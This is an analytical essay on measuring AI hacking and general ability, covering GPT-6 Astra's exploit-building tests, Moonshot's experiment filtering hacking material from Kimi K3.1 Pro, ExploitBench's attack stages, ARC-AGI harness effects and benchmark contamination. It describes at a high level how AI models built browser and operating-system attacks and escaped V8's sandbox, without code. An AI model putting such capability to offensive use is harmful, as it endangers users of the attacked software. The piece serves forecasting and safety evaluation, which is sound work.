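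On 7 August 2026, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out this rating for Astra, which was still in development. It had rated previous models no higher than High, the level below. By 1 September it had concluded that Astra met the threshold, as it explained in *Path to Astra* (2026), and it released the model two days later with additional safeguards.

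OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes the expert-led tests behind the rating. Specialists gave Astra a goal, source code and ordinary research tools, and supervised it for safety but offered no ideas. Astra took 29 hours to build a working attack on a browser. The specialists then realised that this copy of the browser lacked some of its normal protections, and Astra took another 12 hours to adapt the attack to the official version. It also went from an ordinary user's access to full control of a well-protected operating system within 12 hours.

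*Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, by Irregular, a security company that worked with OpenAI, compares Astra's scores with those of its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. Irregular's hardest set of tests, FrontierCyber, uses real software and devices with no planted flaws. Astra solved 86 of 226 challenges, and Sol solved 34. The success rate rose from 14% to 63% on easy challenges, from 15% to 30% on medium ones and from 17% to 39% on hard ones. These difficulty ratings were Irregular's rough predictions, and Sol did slightly better on the "hard" challenges than on the "easy" ones. Neither model solved any of the seven challenges in the top difficulty category.

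Irregular saw no successful attack on a fully protected target, which seems to conflict with OpenAI's rating. The difference may come from effort, because OpenAI's specialists let Astra work for many hours with up to 64 helper agents. The rating's definition refers to "many" well-protected systems, but OpenAI describes successful attacks on one browser and one operating system.

The rating indicates what Astra might do in the wrong hands, but it doesn't show whether a top human specialist could have built the same attacks faster. Astra also may not be much cheaper than Sol per success. Irregular estimated that each success would cost about a third as much with Astra if both models had the same price per unit of text. But Astra's price is 2.5 times Sol's, according to Artificial Analysis (2026), a company that tests AI models, which would bring the cost per success to about 83% of Sol's (2.5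 / 3).

### Astra's uneven results outside security

OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* presents the model as a broad advance resulting from work on pretraining, reinforcement learning and alignment. It lists leading results in software engineering, computer use and science as well as security, and a score of 98% on the hardest tier of FrontierMath.

Astra did less well on other general tests. TechSpot's *OpenAI welcomes the "AGI era" with GPT-6 Astra* reports that it scored 57.2% on Humanity's Last Exam and trailed several Claude models both there and on Artificial Analysis's general index. OODA Loop's *OpenAI’s GPT-6 Astra on Artificial Analysis benchmarks* reproduces an early summary of that index, which described Astra's performance as similar to Sol's, with significant gains on a separate coding index. But on 9 September Artificial Analysis put Astra at 53 points on the general index, level with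 the leading Claude model and 6 points above Sol. Astra's general improvement therefore looks small or moderate, depending on which result one uses.

The table compares Astra with Sol in security, biology and general ability. The first three biology results come from SecureBio, a non-profit that tested Astra for OpenAI. The other results, apart from the general index, come from Irregular and OpenAI.

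| Test | What it measures | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|---|
| FrontierCyber | Attacks on real products | 15% | 38% |
| CyScenarioBench | Long attacks with many stages | 27% | 59% |
| SRE-Bench, four attempts | Working out how a program functions without its source code | 68.7% | 99.2% |
| Atomic Challenges, flaws | Finding and exploiting flaws | 85% | 100% |
| Atomic Challenges, evasion | Evasion | 51% | 52% |
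| ReproBAIT | Rebuilding biological AI models from published papers | 69% | 83% |
| Human Pathogen Capabilities Test | Biology | 66.5% | 65.9% |
| WCB | Biology | 67.6% | 61.6% |
| AAV packaging (correlation) | Predicting laboratory results for virus shells | 0.529 | 0.528 |
| Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index | General ability | 47 | 53 |

The biology results varied by type of task. Astra improved at rebuilding AI models from papers, which is mainly a programming job, but barely changed or got worse on the other three tests. Exceptions included a rise from 0.30 to 0.40 in predicting how mutations affect one human protein. Astra also got better at finding mistakes in OpenAI's research code.

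The results fit best with an improvement in long computer tasks whose results software can check. Hacking, programming and rebuilding a published model are all tasks of this kind, so practice at some of them may have helped with the others. A uniform rise in general ability should have raised the biology scores too, and hacking exercises alone can't easily explain the gains in mathematics and computer use.

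OpenAI could also have produced the same pattern by training Astra separately for each of these skills. OpenAI says only that it used diverse data and reinforcement learning to teach the model to reason, which would be true in either case.

The flat evasion score is weak evidence that the hacking skill came from targeted work. If better programming and planning improved every part of hacking, the evasion score should have risen at least a little, since 51% left plenty of room for improvement. But evasion may depend on specialised knowledge that programming practice doesn't provide. The score would then stay flat even if transfer had produced most of the other gains.

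## Kimi K3 and K3.1 Pro: what removing hacking material did

Neither Anthropic nor OpenAI has published results for a copy of its model trained without hacking exercises, so outsiders can only guess how much those exercises matter. The Chinese company Moonshot AI has published a similar comparison. In October 2026 it compared two versions of its model Kimi K3.1 Pro, after removing material about hacking from one version's training. That version did slightly worse at hacking than the other but far better than the previous model, Kimi K3.

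### Strong in general, weak at hacking

Moonshot announced K3 in July 2026 as an open-weight model, which means that anyone can download its parameters and run or modify it. On general tests it came close to the best closed models. Artificial Analysis gave it 57 points on its general index, against 60 for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 and 59 for GPT-5.6 Sol, according to The Decoder's *Kimi's open model K3 nears GPT-5.6 Sol and Fable 5*. (Artificial Analysis evidently rescaled the index later, since Sol had only 47 points in September.)

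K3 did much worse when AISI and its American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), tested its hacking. Their *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) gives K3 32% on ExploitBench, a test of building attacks from known flaws. The leading American models averaged 76%, according to The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin*. K3 didn't take full control of the target in any of the 41 tasks, while the leading American models did so in 20 on average.

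On "The Last Ones", AISI's simulated 32-step attack on a company network, K3 reached step 17 on average and the leading models reached step 28.5. K3 finished the attack in one of its ten attempts, while the two most reliable models had finished it in six and seven.

Refusals don't explain the gap, because K3's safeguards did not stop it from attempting the attacks and the testers had switched off the American models' safeguards. K3 was the best open-weight model at hacking so far, ahead of Chinese company Z.ai's GLM-5.2, which scored 24% on ExploitBench and reached step 11 on the network.

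### How ExploitBench works

*ExploitBench* (Lee and Brumley, 2026) collects 41 real flaws in V8, which runs web pages' code in Chrome and several other browsers. For each one, the model gets the flawed source code, a short description, ordinary programming tools, and the V8 developers' patch for the flaw. It therefore has to build an attack that uses the flaw but doesn't have to find the flaw itself. V8's normal defences stay on, whereas some of the browser's defences were off in Anthropic's Firefox test.

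The model has 300 turns, each with one round of reasoning and one tool call. Lee and Brumley limit turns because a limit on money or time would penalise models whose developers charge more or serve them more slowly.

An attack on V8 usually goes through several stages, which the benchmark divides into 16 milestones. For each stage, the table shows the number of flaws, out of 41, for which each model reached at least one milestone, counting the best results from three runs. Kimi K2.6 is the model Moonshot released before K3.

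| Stage of the attack | Milestones | Kimi K2.6 | GPT-5.5 | Claude Mythos Preview |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Make V8 run the flawed code | 2 | 41 | 41 | 41 |
| Trigger the flaw, for example by causing a crash | 3 | 16 | 27 | 37 |
| Gain control of memory inside V8's sandbox | 4 | 0 | 13 | 35 |
| Gain access to memory outside the sandbox | 5 | 0 | 2 | 21 |
| Redirect the program and run the attacker's own code | 2 | 0 | 1 | 18 |

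The sandbox is a closed-off region of memory meant to contain an attack. Most models get stuck either inside or outside it. GPT-5.5 once redirected the program but did not run its own code in this version of the test.

Software checks every milestone, so no person or second AI model has to judge the result. To check whether an attack can read memory, for example, the grading program hides a random number there and requires the attack to return it. For the final milestone, the attack must rename part of the running program to a random string, which a web page's code normally can't do. The random values change each round and the attack must succeed in all three rounds, so a model can't pass by guessing or reusing an old answer.

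K3 scored 32% without a single takeover, so the score must include credit for the earlier stages. If all 16 milestones count equally, 32% is about five milestones per flaw, which is how many the first two stages contain. K3 could probably trigger many of the flaws but seldom got much further.

### The same model with and without hacking material

K3.1 Pro is K3 with additional training. *Kimi K3.1 Pro* (Maier, 2026) reports that Moonshot used substantially more reinforcement learning than before and ran it jointly across hundreds of domains. The model got better at finding flaws during this training. Kv.by's *Moonshot AI выпустила ИИ-модель Kimi K3.1 Pro* reports that Moonshot attributed this to security material in its training data and exercises.

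Moonshot removed hacking material from two stages of training, according to The News International's *Moonshot AI restricts open-weight hacking ability in new Kimi model*. One was mid-training, in which a developer continues pretraining on a smaller, selected body of text. The other was reinforcement learning, where Moonshot took out exercises that involved researching software flaws. Moonshot said it did this because it did not want to release open weights "that would extend the absolute frontier of cyber capability," according to a statement quoted in The Indian Express.

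Moonshot then tested both versions on xdev-bench-hard, its own benchmark of recently discovered flaws in the Linux kernel (the core of the Linux operating system), Node.js (which runs JavaScript on servers) and JavaScriptCore (the counterpart of V8 in Apple's Safari browser). The table adds results on ExploitBench and on Terminal-Bench 4.0, a test of command-line work. AISI and CAISI measured K3's ExploitBench score. The other added results come from kv.by and IT之家's *月之暗面 2.8 万亿参数 Kimi K3.1 Pro 开放权重，登顶 Agent Arena 开源模型榜*.

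| Model | xdev-bench-hard | ExploitBench | Terminal-Bench 4.0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi K3 | 33.3% | 32% | 13% |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro, unfiltered | 90.5% | – | – |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro, filtered and released | 81.0% | 74.7% | 65.7% |
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | 85.7% | – | 42.3% |
| GLM-5.3 | 57.1% | 54.4% | 41.8% |

### How much of the gain survived

The unfiltered version gained 90.5 − 33.3 = 57.2 points over K3, and the filtered version gained 81.0 − 33.3 = 47.7. Without the hacking material, the model therefore kept

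47.7 / 57.2 = 83% of the gain

This figure may understate the filter's effect, because points are harder to gain near the top of a test. The filtered version failed 19% of the tasks and the unfiltered version 9.5%, so removing the material doubled the failure rate.

Log-odds allow for this. The odds of success are p / (1 − p), the ratio of successes to failures, and the log-odds are the natural logarithm of that ratio. K3's odds were 0.5, the filtered version's were about 4.3, and the unfiltered version's were about 9.5. The log-odds are −0.69, 1.45 and 2.25, so the share of the gain that survived is

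(1.45 + 0.69) / (2.25 + 0.69) = 73%

The Epoch Capabilities Index also assumes that log-odds rise linearly with capability. CAISI uses a similar scale, on which 400 points mean a tenfold increase in the odds. On that scale, the filter would have removed about 140 points from a gain of about 510.

The choice of scale matters most when someone wants to apply the result to a different test. Suppose a harder test cut every model's odds of success to a twentieth. K3 would score 2%, the filtered version 18% and the unfiltered version 32%. With the same models, the share of the gain that the filtered version kept would fall to about half in percentage points but stay at 73% in log-odds. Log-odds are therefore the better choice, provided that harder tasks reduce all the models' odds by the same factor.

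A bigger problem is that xdev-bench-hard seems to have only 21 tasks, since every published score on it is a multiple of 1/21. If so, K3 solved 7 of them, the filtered version 17 and the unfiltered version 19. Two equally skilled models could easily differ by two tasks, so Moonshot's experiment is weak evidence that the filter reduced hacking skill at all. If the filtered and unfiltered versions had each solved one task more or one fewer, then in log-odds the share of the improvement over K3 that survived filtering could have been as low as 50% or as high as 100%.

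The evidence that K3.1 Pro improved on K3 is much stronger. A difference of ten tasks out of 21 is very unlikely to be chance, and the filtered version also scored more than twice as high as K3 on ExploitBench. Its score of 74.7% was close to the average of the leading American models in July, though Moonshot ran the test itself and may have used different settings from AISI and CAISI.

### What the surviving gain says about transfer

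Probably less than three quarters of K3.1 Pro's new hacking skill came from training in other domains. The experiment's results suggest a share of about three quarters, but the filter may have missed a lot of relevant material. An exercise in repairing a program that crashes can teach a model how memory errors arise, even if it never mentions security. No account of Moonshot's experiment describes how the company identified hacking material or how much it removed.

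Suppose, as an invented example, that hacking material contributed 28.5 points to the unfiltered version's score and the filter caught a third of it. If each third contributed equally, the score would fall by 9.5 points, the same drop Moonshot observed. Training in other domains would then account for only half of the gain, rather than 83%.

Moonshot also started from K3, which was already pretrained, and filtered only the later stages of training. K3.1 Pro therefore kept whatever K3 had learned about hacking from the web. More practice at programming and other long tasks may have taught the model to use that knowledge. This would still be transfer, but it might not work as well in a model whose pretraining data contained nothing about hacking.

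Even a perfect filter would not have shown how much each of the two causes contributed. Suppose programming exercises or hacking exercises alone would bring a model to 80% on a hacking test, and both together would bring it to 90%. Removing either kind would lower the score by only ten points, so an experimenter who removed just one would think it hardly mattered. Moonshot's result shows how much the hacking material added on top of everything else, which could be much less than it would have achieved alone.

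With those reservations, the experiment is the best public evidence that other skills carry over to hacking in a large model. The experiments on small models rarely tested hacking, and K3.1 Pro has 2.8 trillion parameters. Its hacking skill rose steeply even though its developer tried to limit it. That makes Anthropic's account of Mythos Preview, in which hacking skill emerged without explicit training, easier to believe. It also means a forecaster shouldn't expect a model's hacking skill to stop improving just because the developer has filtered the later stages of training.

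However, other things matter besides general skill with computers. DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash and GLM-5.3 had almost the same score on Terminal-Bench, but DeepSeek's model scored 29 points higher on xdev-bench-hard. It also beat the filtered K3.1 Pro on xdev-bench-hard by 5 points, or one task, despite scoring 23 points lower on Terminal-Bench. DeepSeek may have trained its model more heavily on security. Better programming could also explain part of its lead over GLM-5.3, since it scored 77.0% on the software engineering benchmark DeepSWE and GLM-5.3 scored 66.9%.

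### Whether hacking material helps with coding

Comparing Moonshot's two versions could also have tested transfer in the other direction, from hacking to programming. If practice at hacking makes a model a better programmer, the filtered version should be worse at programming than the unfiltered one.

Moonshot said the filtered version had retained general coding skills, The Indian Express reports. But the results table that IT之家 reproduces has coding scores only for that version, so they can't be compared with the unfiltered version's.

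Those scores do show that a model can program very well without the material that Moonshot removed. On Terminal-Bench 4.0, K3.1 Pro was less than a point behind Claude Opus 5.5 and more than seven points ahead of GPT-6 Astra. It scored 51.7% on SWE Marathon, another coding benchmark, which was the highest of the six models. It did much worse on Program Bench, with 31.5% compared with 65.0% for Opus 5.5. The unfiltered version might or might not have done better on any of these tests.

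news.at's *Kimi K3.1 Pro* reports that K3 scored 55.95% on Moonshot's own test of long coding tasks and the filtered K3.1 Pro scored 61.2%. Moonshot could answer much of the question of whether hacking material helps with programming by publishing the unfiltered version's score. If that was also about 61%, the material probably contributes little.

### Why K3 was weak at hacking

One possible explanation for K3's weakness is distillation, which means training a model on another model's outputs. Forkast reports that Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, accused Moonshot of "large-scale, covert industrial distillation" of Anthropic's Fable model. The Decoder suggests that this could explain K3's uneven scores. Anthropic's safeguards block advanced hacking requests, so Claude's answers would include plenty of programming and very little hacking, and a model trained on them would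 learn to program without learning to hack.

The explanation is plausible, but the allegation is unproven, and the scores don't strongly support it. A company that spent little on hacking exercises would get the same result. K3 was also well behind the leading models in mathematics, according to The Decoder's *Moonshot AI releases Kimi K3 open weights and infrastructure* (2026), and safeguards against hacking wouldn't cause that.

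Distillation, or training on another model's solutions, could have limited K3 in a different way. In the experiments on small models, skills learned through distillation transferred to other subjects less reliably than skills learned through reinforcement learning. A model trained mostly by distillation might therefore do well on familiar kinds of task and poorly on others, regardless of what the safeguards had blocked. More reinforcement learning would then help, as it apparently did with K3.1 Pro, but it would also help a model that had never been distilled and had too little reinforcement learning.

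K3 scored 13% on Terminal-Bench 4.0, which suggests a broader weakness in long computer tasks. That weakness would also limit K3 in a long attack on a network, which depends on command-line work too. The filtered K3.1 Pro scored 65.7%, so the additional training improved command-line work and hacking together.

K3's hacking was also less unusual than it seems when compared with the leading models. Artificial Analysis rated K3 about level with GPT-5.5 in general ability, and GPT-5.5 had no full takeovers in Lee and Brumley's main test either, though it achieved one when they let it use OpenAI's programming tool. On "The Last Ones", K3's average of 17 steps was close to that of Claude Opus 4.6 in April. AISI had earlier estimated that open-weight models were four to seven months behind the best closed ones in hacking, and K3 fits that pattern reasonably well without any special explanation.

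## ARC-AGI and ExploitBench: what a solved benchmark shows

GPT-6 Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench in September 2026, a month before Kimi K3.1 Pro scored 74.7%. Astra also scored 99.9% on ARC-AGI-3, a set of puzzle games that test how well an AI system learns something new. According to Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026), OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, said he personally believed the company had reached artificial general intelligence (AGI). Near-perfect scores on two such different tests could well mean that AI has become more general, but a developer can also raise a score by training for one kind of test.

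### Puzzles that are hard to prepare for

The AI researcher François Chollet introduced the first ARC-AGI benchmark in 2019. Each puzzle shows a few pairs of coloured grids, in which a rule turns the first grid into the second. The solver has to work out the rule and apply it to a new grid. In an invented example, the rule is that every shape falls to the bottom of the grid and turns red if it lands on another shape.

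Chollet wanted to measure how well a system learns new tasks, because a developer can make a system highly skilled at a familiar task by giving it enough practice. *ARC-AGI-2* explains that every puzzle is unique, so nobody should be able to prepare for it. The puzzles require no language or facts about the world, only basic ideas such as counting and symmetry, and ordinary people can solve them without training.

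Language models did badly on these puzzles until December 2024, when OpenAI's reasoning model o3 scored 75.7%, or 87.5% with far more computing power. ARC Prize (2025), the foundation that runs the benchmarks, later said this was when AI "moved beyond pure memorization." But OpenAI had trained o3 on some of the public practice puzzles, and Chollet did not consider o3 AGI, partly because it still failed some very easy puzzles.

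In March 2025, ARC Prize released ARC-AGI-2, which has the same format but more complex rules. Among the first models tested, Gemini 2.0 Flash scored 1.3%, DeepSeek-R1 scored 0.3% and Claude 3.7 scored 0%, according to eWeek. The best commercial model that ARC Prize had verified by December 2025 scored 37.6%.

ARC-AGI-3 followed in March 2026. ARC Prize's *Announcing ARC-AGI-3* (2026) describes it as a collection of turn-based games with no instructions, rules or stated goals. A player must explore each game to find out how it works and what counts as winning. The score depends on how many actions an AI needs compared with people. That spring, GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 scored below 1%, according to The Decoder's *Even the latest AI models make three systematic reasoning errors*.

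The table gives a selection of scores from ARC Prize's *Results*.

| Model | Date (2026) | ARC-AGI-1 | ARC-AGI-2 | ARC-AGI-3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | July | 97.5% | 92.5% | 7.8% |
| Claude Opus 5 | July | 97.5% | 90.4% | 30.2% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | September | 98.5% | 89.2% | 35.0% |
| GPT-6 Astra | September | 98.5% | 95.0% | 99.95% |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | September | 96.5% | 83.9% | 72.4% |
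| Inkling 2 Small | November | 96.5% | 81.7% | 2.6% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | November | 98.5% | 93.8% | 97.7% |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | November | 98.5% | 95.8% | 100% |

The best models have therefore nearly or completely solved all three versions. But a high score on one version has been a poor predictor of the score on the next. Claude Sonnet 5.5 and Inkling 2 Small, a model from Thinking Machines, are almost level on the first two versions and 70 points apart on the third. GPT-5.6 Sol scored 92.5% on ARC-AGI-2 but 7.8% on ARC-AGI-3, so its ARC-AGI-2 score would have been weak evidence in July that it could learn new tasks well.

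### How much the harness contributed

Part of that surprise came from the harness, the software that connects a model to a test. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) reports that the official harness threw away Sol's private reasoning after every move and dropped the oldest moves once the record passed 175,000 characters. Sol had to work out the game again each turn, with only brief notes to help. When OpenAI kept the reasoning and summarised old moves instead of deleting them, Sol's score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%.

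Astra's score depended on the harness too. According to ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, Astra scored 62.7% with the standard harness, which treats all developers' models alike, and 99.9% with an adapter that uses OpenAI's own memory features. With the adapter, it scored 96.7% even with reasoning set to "none".

Many news reports compared Astra's 99.9% with Sol's 7.8%, but those scores came from different harnesses, as The Next Web's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* explains. With the standard harness, the score rose from 7.8% to 62.7% in two months, which is still a very large gain.

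The choice of harness can also change which model comes first. *ARC Prize 2026* (Faisal, 2026) reports that Claude Fable 5.2 leads with the standard harness, at 81.2% to GPT-6.2 Astra's 70.3%. The standard harness is better for comparing developers, but the adapter is probably the better guide to what a model can do in a real product, which would normally keep a record of its work.

Strands Agents, which makes harness software, reports that Claude Opus 5 scored 99.95% using that software. The model's score on the official leaderboard is 30.2%. If the Strands result holds on games Strands had not seen while building its software, Opus 5 already had most of the necessary ability in July. Part of the apparent jump between models would then come from a change in how well the test elicited that ability.

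### What Astra's score says about generality

The human baseline for ARC-AGI-3 comes from about 500 members of the public. For each level, ARC Prize took the median number of actions among the people who completed it. With the adapter, Astra needed fewer actions than the baseline on 96% of levels, and 51.7% fewer on average. It learned the games more efficiently than a typical successful player, but the comparison doesn't show how it would do against the best puzzle solvers.

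Astra's methods suggest that programming skill helped it solve the games. It invented a compact notation, similar to computer code, to record where objects were and which moves to make next. In a separate test where it could run programs, it wrote software for each game. For a maze with guards, it first wrote a program to find routes, then added rules for combat and a model of the guards' patrols. A model with a lot of programming practice would plausibly approach an unfamiliar game this way, but only an ablation could show that the practice caused the improvement.

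ARC Prize considers Astra a major advance but does not claim it is AGI. The games have fixed rules and definite goals, unlike most real problems. They also have similar formats, so a developer could build thousands more like them for training. OpenAI says the settings it changed do not specifically target ARC-AGI-3, but this leaves open whether Astra was trained on similar games.

In *ARC Prize 2025*, Chollet, Knoop and colleagues (2026) argue that leading models' reasoning is still tied to the knowledge they have acquired, which creates "new forms of benchmark contamination." A model that has never seen a test puzzle may still have practised on so many similar ones that few of its rules are new to the model.

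Specialised work has greatly raised scores in the annual ARC Prize contest. Faisal reports that the winning score on ARC-AGI-2 rose from 24.03% in 2025 to 91.25% in 2026. A model with only 76 million parameters, trained from scratch, scored 35.69% on the contest's public leaderboard. That is close to the best commercial model's score in December 2025, although the two may have been tested on different puzzles. A model that small presumably can't do much else, so a respectable score on a test of general learning doesn't require general ability.

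### Why Astra fell from 100% to 39%

ExploitBench, which tests the ability to build attacks on Chrome's V8 component, has a similar problem because models may have read about the V8 flaws it uses in training. OpenAI was concerned that this had affected the scores, so it built a new version from 20 serious V8 flaws from June to August 2026. Astra scored 39.0% on the new version.

| Test | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
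|---|---|---|
| ExploitBench, original | 78.5% | 100% |
| ExploitBench, June–August 2026 | 5.5% | 39.0% |
| ExploitGym, another test of building attacks | 30.3% | 42.4% |

Sol's 5.5% is misleadingly low because the test cut it off after 300 turns. With fewer limits it scored 11.5%.

The new flaws may be harder to exploit. An attack has to work on official releases of Chrome, and OpenAI warns that some of the flaws may not allow an attacker to run code at all. If five of the 20 flaws didn't allow it, the highest possible score would be 75%, and Astra's 39% would be just over half of that (39 / 75 = 52%). To explain the whole fall from 100%, about 12 of the 20 would have to be impossible to exploit this way.

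Astra may also have seen leaked answers for many of the original flaws, because security researchers often publish an explanation of a flaw after developers repair it, and sometimes a working attack. But leaks can't explain all of its skill. It succeeded on the recent flaws about 3.4 times as often as Sol did with fewer limits, and it found and used two previously unreported flaws.

Astra's skill could also be real but tied to familiar material. A model that hasn't memorized any particular attack could still have learned techniques that work best on older versions of V8. Those techniques become less useful when V8's developers change its defences. This matters to a forecaster almost as much as leaked answers, because attackers usually want to break into current software.

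Sol's score may also have fallen partly because the scoring changed. The original benchmark has milestones for the early stages of an attack, while OpenAI describes the new results as rates of running the attacker's own code. If the new version gives no credit for partial attacks, that alone would have lowered Sol's score. It can't explain Astra's fall, because Astra had a perfect score on the original benchmark and so had completed every stage.

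An experiment could separate the effect of leaked answers from the effect of harder flaws. Suppose one model's training data ends in December 2025 and another's ends in June 2026, and both attempt flaws published each month from October 2025 to September 2026. If leaked answers matter, the older model's score should drop for flaws published from January onwards, and the newer model's from July onwards. If the flaws are getting harder, both scores should fall in the same months.

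Researchers could test whether a model depends on familiar material by giving it new flaws in another browser's code, such as Safari's JavaScriptCore engine. Human specialists would need to match these with equally recent V8 flaws of the same difficulty. A model that did much worse on the JavaScriptCore flaws would have a narrower skill than its ExploitBench score suggests.

### Saturation below 100%

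A benchmark can stop separating the best models before any of them reaches 100%, because some of its questions may be faulty. The official answer may be wrong, the wording may have two reasonable interpretations, or the task may be impossible. If the official answers to 6 questions out of 100 are wrong, a model that answers everything correctly will score 94%. A score of 99% on the same test is suspicious, because the model must have given at least five of the wrong official answers, perhaps after seeing them in its training data.

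ARC-AGI-1 may have a ceiling of this kind. Ten models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic have scored exactly 98.5% since June 2026, and no model has scored higher. Their scores on ARC-AGI-2 range from 89.2% to 95.8%, so they are not equally good at such puzzles. They probably all fail the same small part of ARC-AGI-1, which could be faulty, ambiguous or just unusually difficult.

An audit can estimate the ceiling. Suppose the best model answers 190 of 200 questions correctly (95%). Experts examine the ten questions it missed and find that eight are faulty. If the other questions are sound, the ceiling is 192 / 200 = 96%, and the model has answered 99% of the sound questions correctly. The auditors should also check a random sample of the questions the model got right. Otherwise they would miss any faulty questions where the model's answer matched an incorrect official one.

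### How a ceiling hides a gap

Near the ceiling, two models can have almost the same score and very different abilities. The formula behind the Epoch Capabilities Index shows why. Suppose model X has a capability of 160 and model Y has a capability of 175. They take a benchmark with a difficulty of 140 and a slope of 0.2, and 4% of its questions are faulty, so that no model can get them right. Their expected scores are

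X: 0.96 / (1 + e^(−0.2 × 20)) = 94.3%

Y: 0.96 / (1 + e^(−0.2 × 35)) = 95.9%

The difference is less than two points, which chance could easily produce or reverse on a test of 100 questions. On a harder benchmark with a difficulty of 170, the same slope and no faulty questions, X would score 12% and Y 73%.

Gemini 3.8 Flash and GPT-6 Astra both scored 98.5% on ARC-AGI-1, but Astra was 6 points ahead on ARC-AGI-2 and 65 points ahead on ARC-AGI-3. The harness may account for some of the ARC-AGI-3 gap, though Astra scored 62.7% with the standard harness, still far above Gemini's 35%.

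Benchmarks tend to saturate within one to three years, according to Epoch AI, and a forecaster who keeps using a saturated benchmark will think that progress has stopped. ARC-AGI-3 was saturated in less than six months, if the adapter scores count. Constantin (2026), in *AI's hacking skills are outgrowing the tests*, reports that agents from the security company Armadin beat every public hacking benchmark within four weeks.

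### One solved test or many

If a model solves only one benchmark, training aimed at that benchmark is a good explanation. That explanation becomes less convincing as the model solves more tests that have little in common. Astra nearly solved ARC-AGI-3, the original ExploitBench, and a benchmark of research-level mathematics. A developer could have trained for each separately, but a broad improvement explains all three more simply.

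Although these tests cover different subjects, software can check whether the model succeeded at each one, so they all suit reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards. That makes it useful to look at benchmarks Astra did not solve. The table shows results from OpenAI's announcement.

| Benchmark | Subject | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|---|
| Terminal-Bench Science | Scientific tasks on a computer | 22.4% | 64.6% |
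| AutomationBench | Professional work | 18.1% | 41.4% |
| Internal database migration tasks | Programming | 42.7% | 63.9% |
| DeepSWE | Software engineering | 72.7% | 74.1% |
| GeneBench Pro | Genetics | 32.3% | 37.1% |
| HealthBench Professional | Medicine | 60.5% | 63.4% |
| MedChemBench | Medicinal chemistry | 47.4% | 49.3% |
| LifeSciBench | Life sciences | 59.9% | 60.3% |

Astra improved on every test, which is some evidence of a general advance. But it gained 20 points or more on three tests of computer and professional work, and at most 5 points on the four tests of medicine and life sciences, where there was plenty of room to improve. SecureBio's tests of Astra showed a similar split. The solved benchmarks are therefore much better evidence of progress in computer tasks than in medicine or biology.

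### A test that could separate the explanations

The best follow-up is a new test of the same skill, written after the model's training and matched to the old test in difficulty for people. For example, if people scored 80% on both tests but a model scored 98% on the old one and 60% on the new one, the model's drop would probably reflect familiarity with the old test, since the human scores show that the new test isn't harder in general. If the model instead scored 95% on the new test, training aimed at the old questions would be an unlikely explanation for its 98%.

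New versions of ARC-AGI only partly meet this standard. ARC-AGI-3 added exploration and long-term memory to the puzzle solving of earlier versions, so a low score could mean that the model or its harness lacked those abilities. ARC-AGI-4, planned for early 2027, will change the task again by testing whether models can create new ideas, according to Faisal. Current models' first scores on it will be informative because developers will have had little chance to train for it, but a low score won't prove that their success on ARC-AGI-3 came from narrow training. New ARC-AGI-3 games in an unfamiliar format would test that better.

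A matched test of the same skill also can't show how far that skill extends. Measuring that would require testing the same model in subjects its developer had little reason to train on. If a new model does much better than its predecessor at solving fresh puzzles, exploiting recent software flaws and answering questions in an obscure subject that nobody trains for, a general advance is the most likely explanation.

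## Forecasts of superhuman coding, hacking and mathematics checked against events

If skills tend to rise together, a forecaster can try to predict when AI will become superhuman at a skill by extrapolating from past scores, as David Levy did for chess. Three such forecasts are specific enough to compare with events. In 2023 Jacob Steinhardt, a machine-learning researcher, wrote an essay about a hypothetical AI model of 2030. In January 2026 Ajeya Cotra, who writes the blog Planned Obsolescence, predicted what models could do by the end of the year. In August 2026 the General-Purpose AI Policy Lab compared models with nine levels of human skill and estimated when they would pass each level.

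### Steinhardt's model of 2030

GPT-4's skill at programming had surprised many people. Steinhardt blamed such surprises on "zeroth-order" forecasts, in which people take the best current system and add whatever improvements feel reasonable. A first-order forecast extends the rate at which performance has been improving, adjusting for anything likely to speed it up or slow it down. Using this method, he expected the model of 2030 to be superhuman at programming, hacking and mathematics.

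In mathematics, he saw a clear trend in scores on MATH, a set of competition problems. Google's Minerva had scored 50%, and the best score had risen by more than 30 percentage points in a year. He also expected easy improvements, such as fewer arithmetic slips. He cited a median forecast of 2028 for an AI gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for the world's best school students. The forecast came from Metaculus, a website that combines many people's predictions. He thought that by 2030 a model would be better than most professional mathematicians at proving clearly stated theorems.

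Steinhardt used similar inputs for his programming forecast. GPT-4 had beaten a strong human baseline on interview-style problems published after its training data ended. On APPS, a harder set of problems, a new system had raised the score from 7.8% to 25.5%. The median Metaculus forecast for reaching 80%, a score he thought only the very best people could beat, was 2027.

He gave no hacking scores from which to extrapolate. He assumed that hacking ability would improve along with coding, and that models would search large programs more thoroughly than people do. He added that a model could practise on open-source software, because it is easy to check whether an attack has worked.

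By 2026 the hacking forecast looked right, and if anything too cautious. Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-6 Astra could already build attacks on browsers and operating systems, though the published tests don't compare them with the best human specialists. Steinhardt had expected this for two reasons, transfer from coding and direct practice at hacking, and the forecast's success doesn't show which of them mattered. Relying on transfer alone is risky, because Kimi K3 was much closer to the leading models in general ability than in hacking.

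The programming forecast is harder to judge, because a model can beat nearly everyone at short problems and still be unable to do a programmer's whole job. Steinhardt expected the model of 2030 to work for the equivalent of several human days before it needed correction, which he called a very rough guess. Astra worked for 29 hours on a single browser attack, which suggests that some models reached roughly this level in 2026.

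### From an Olympiad medal to open problems

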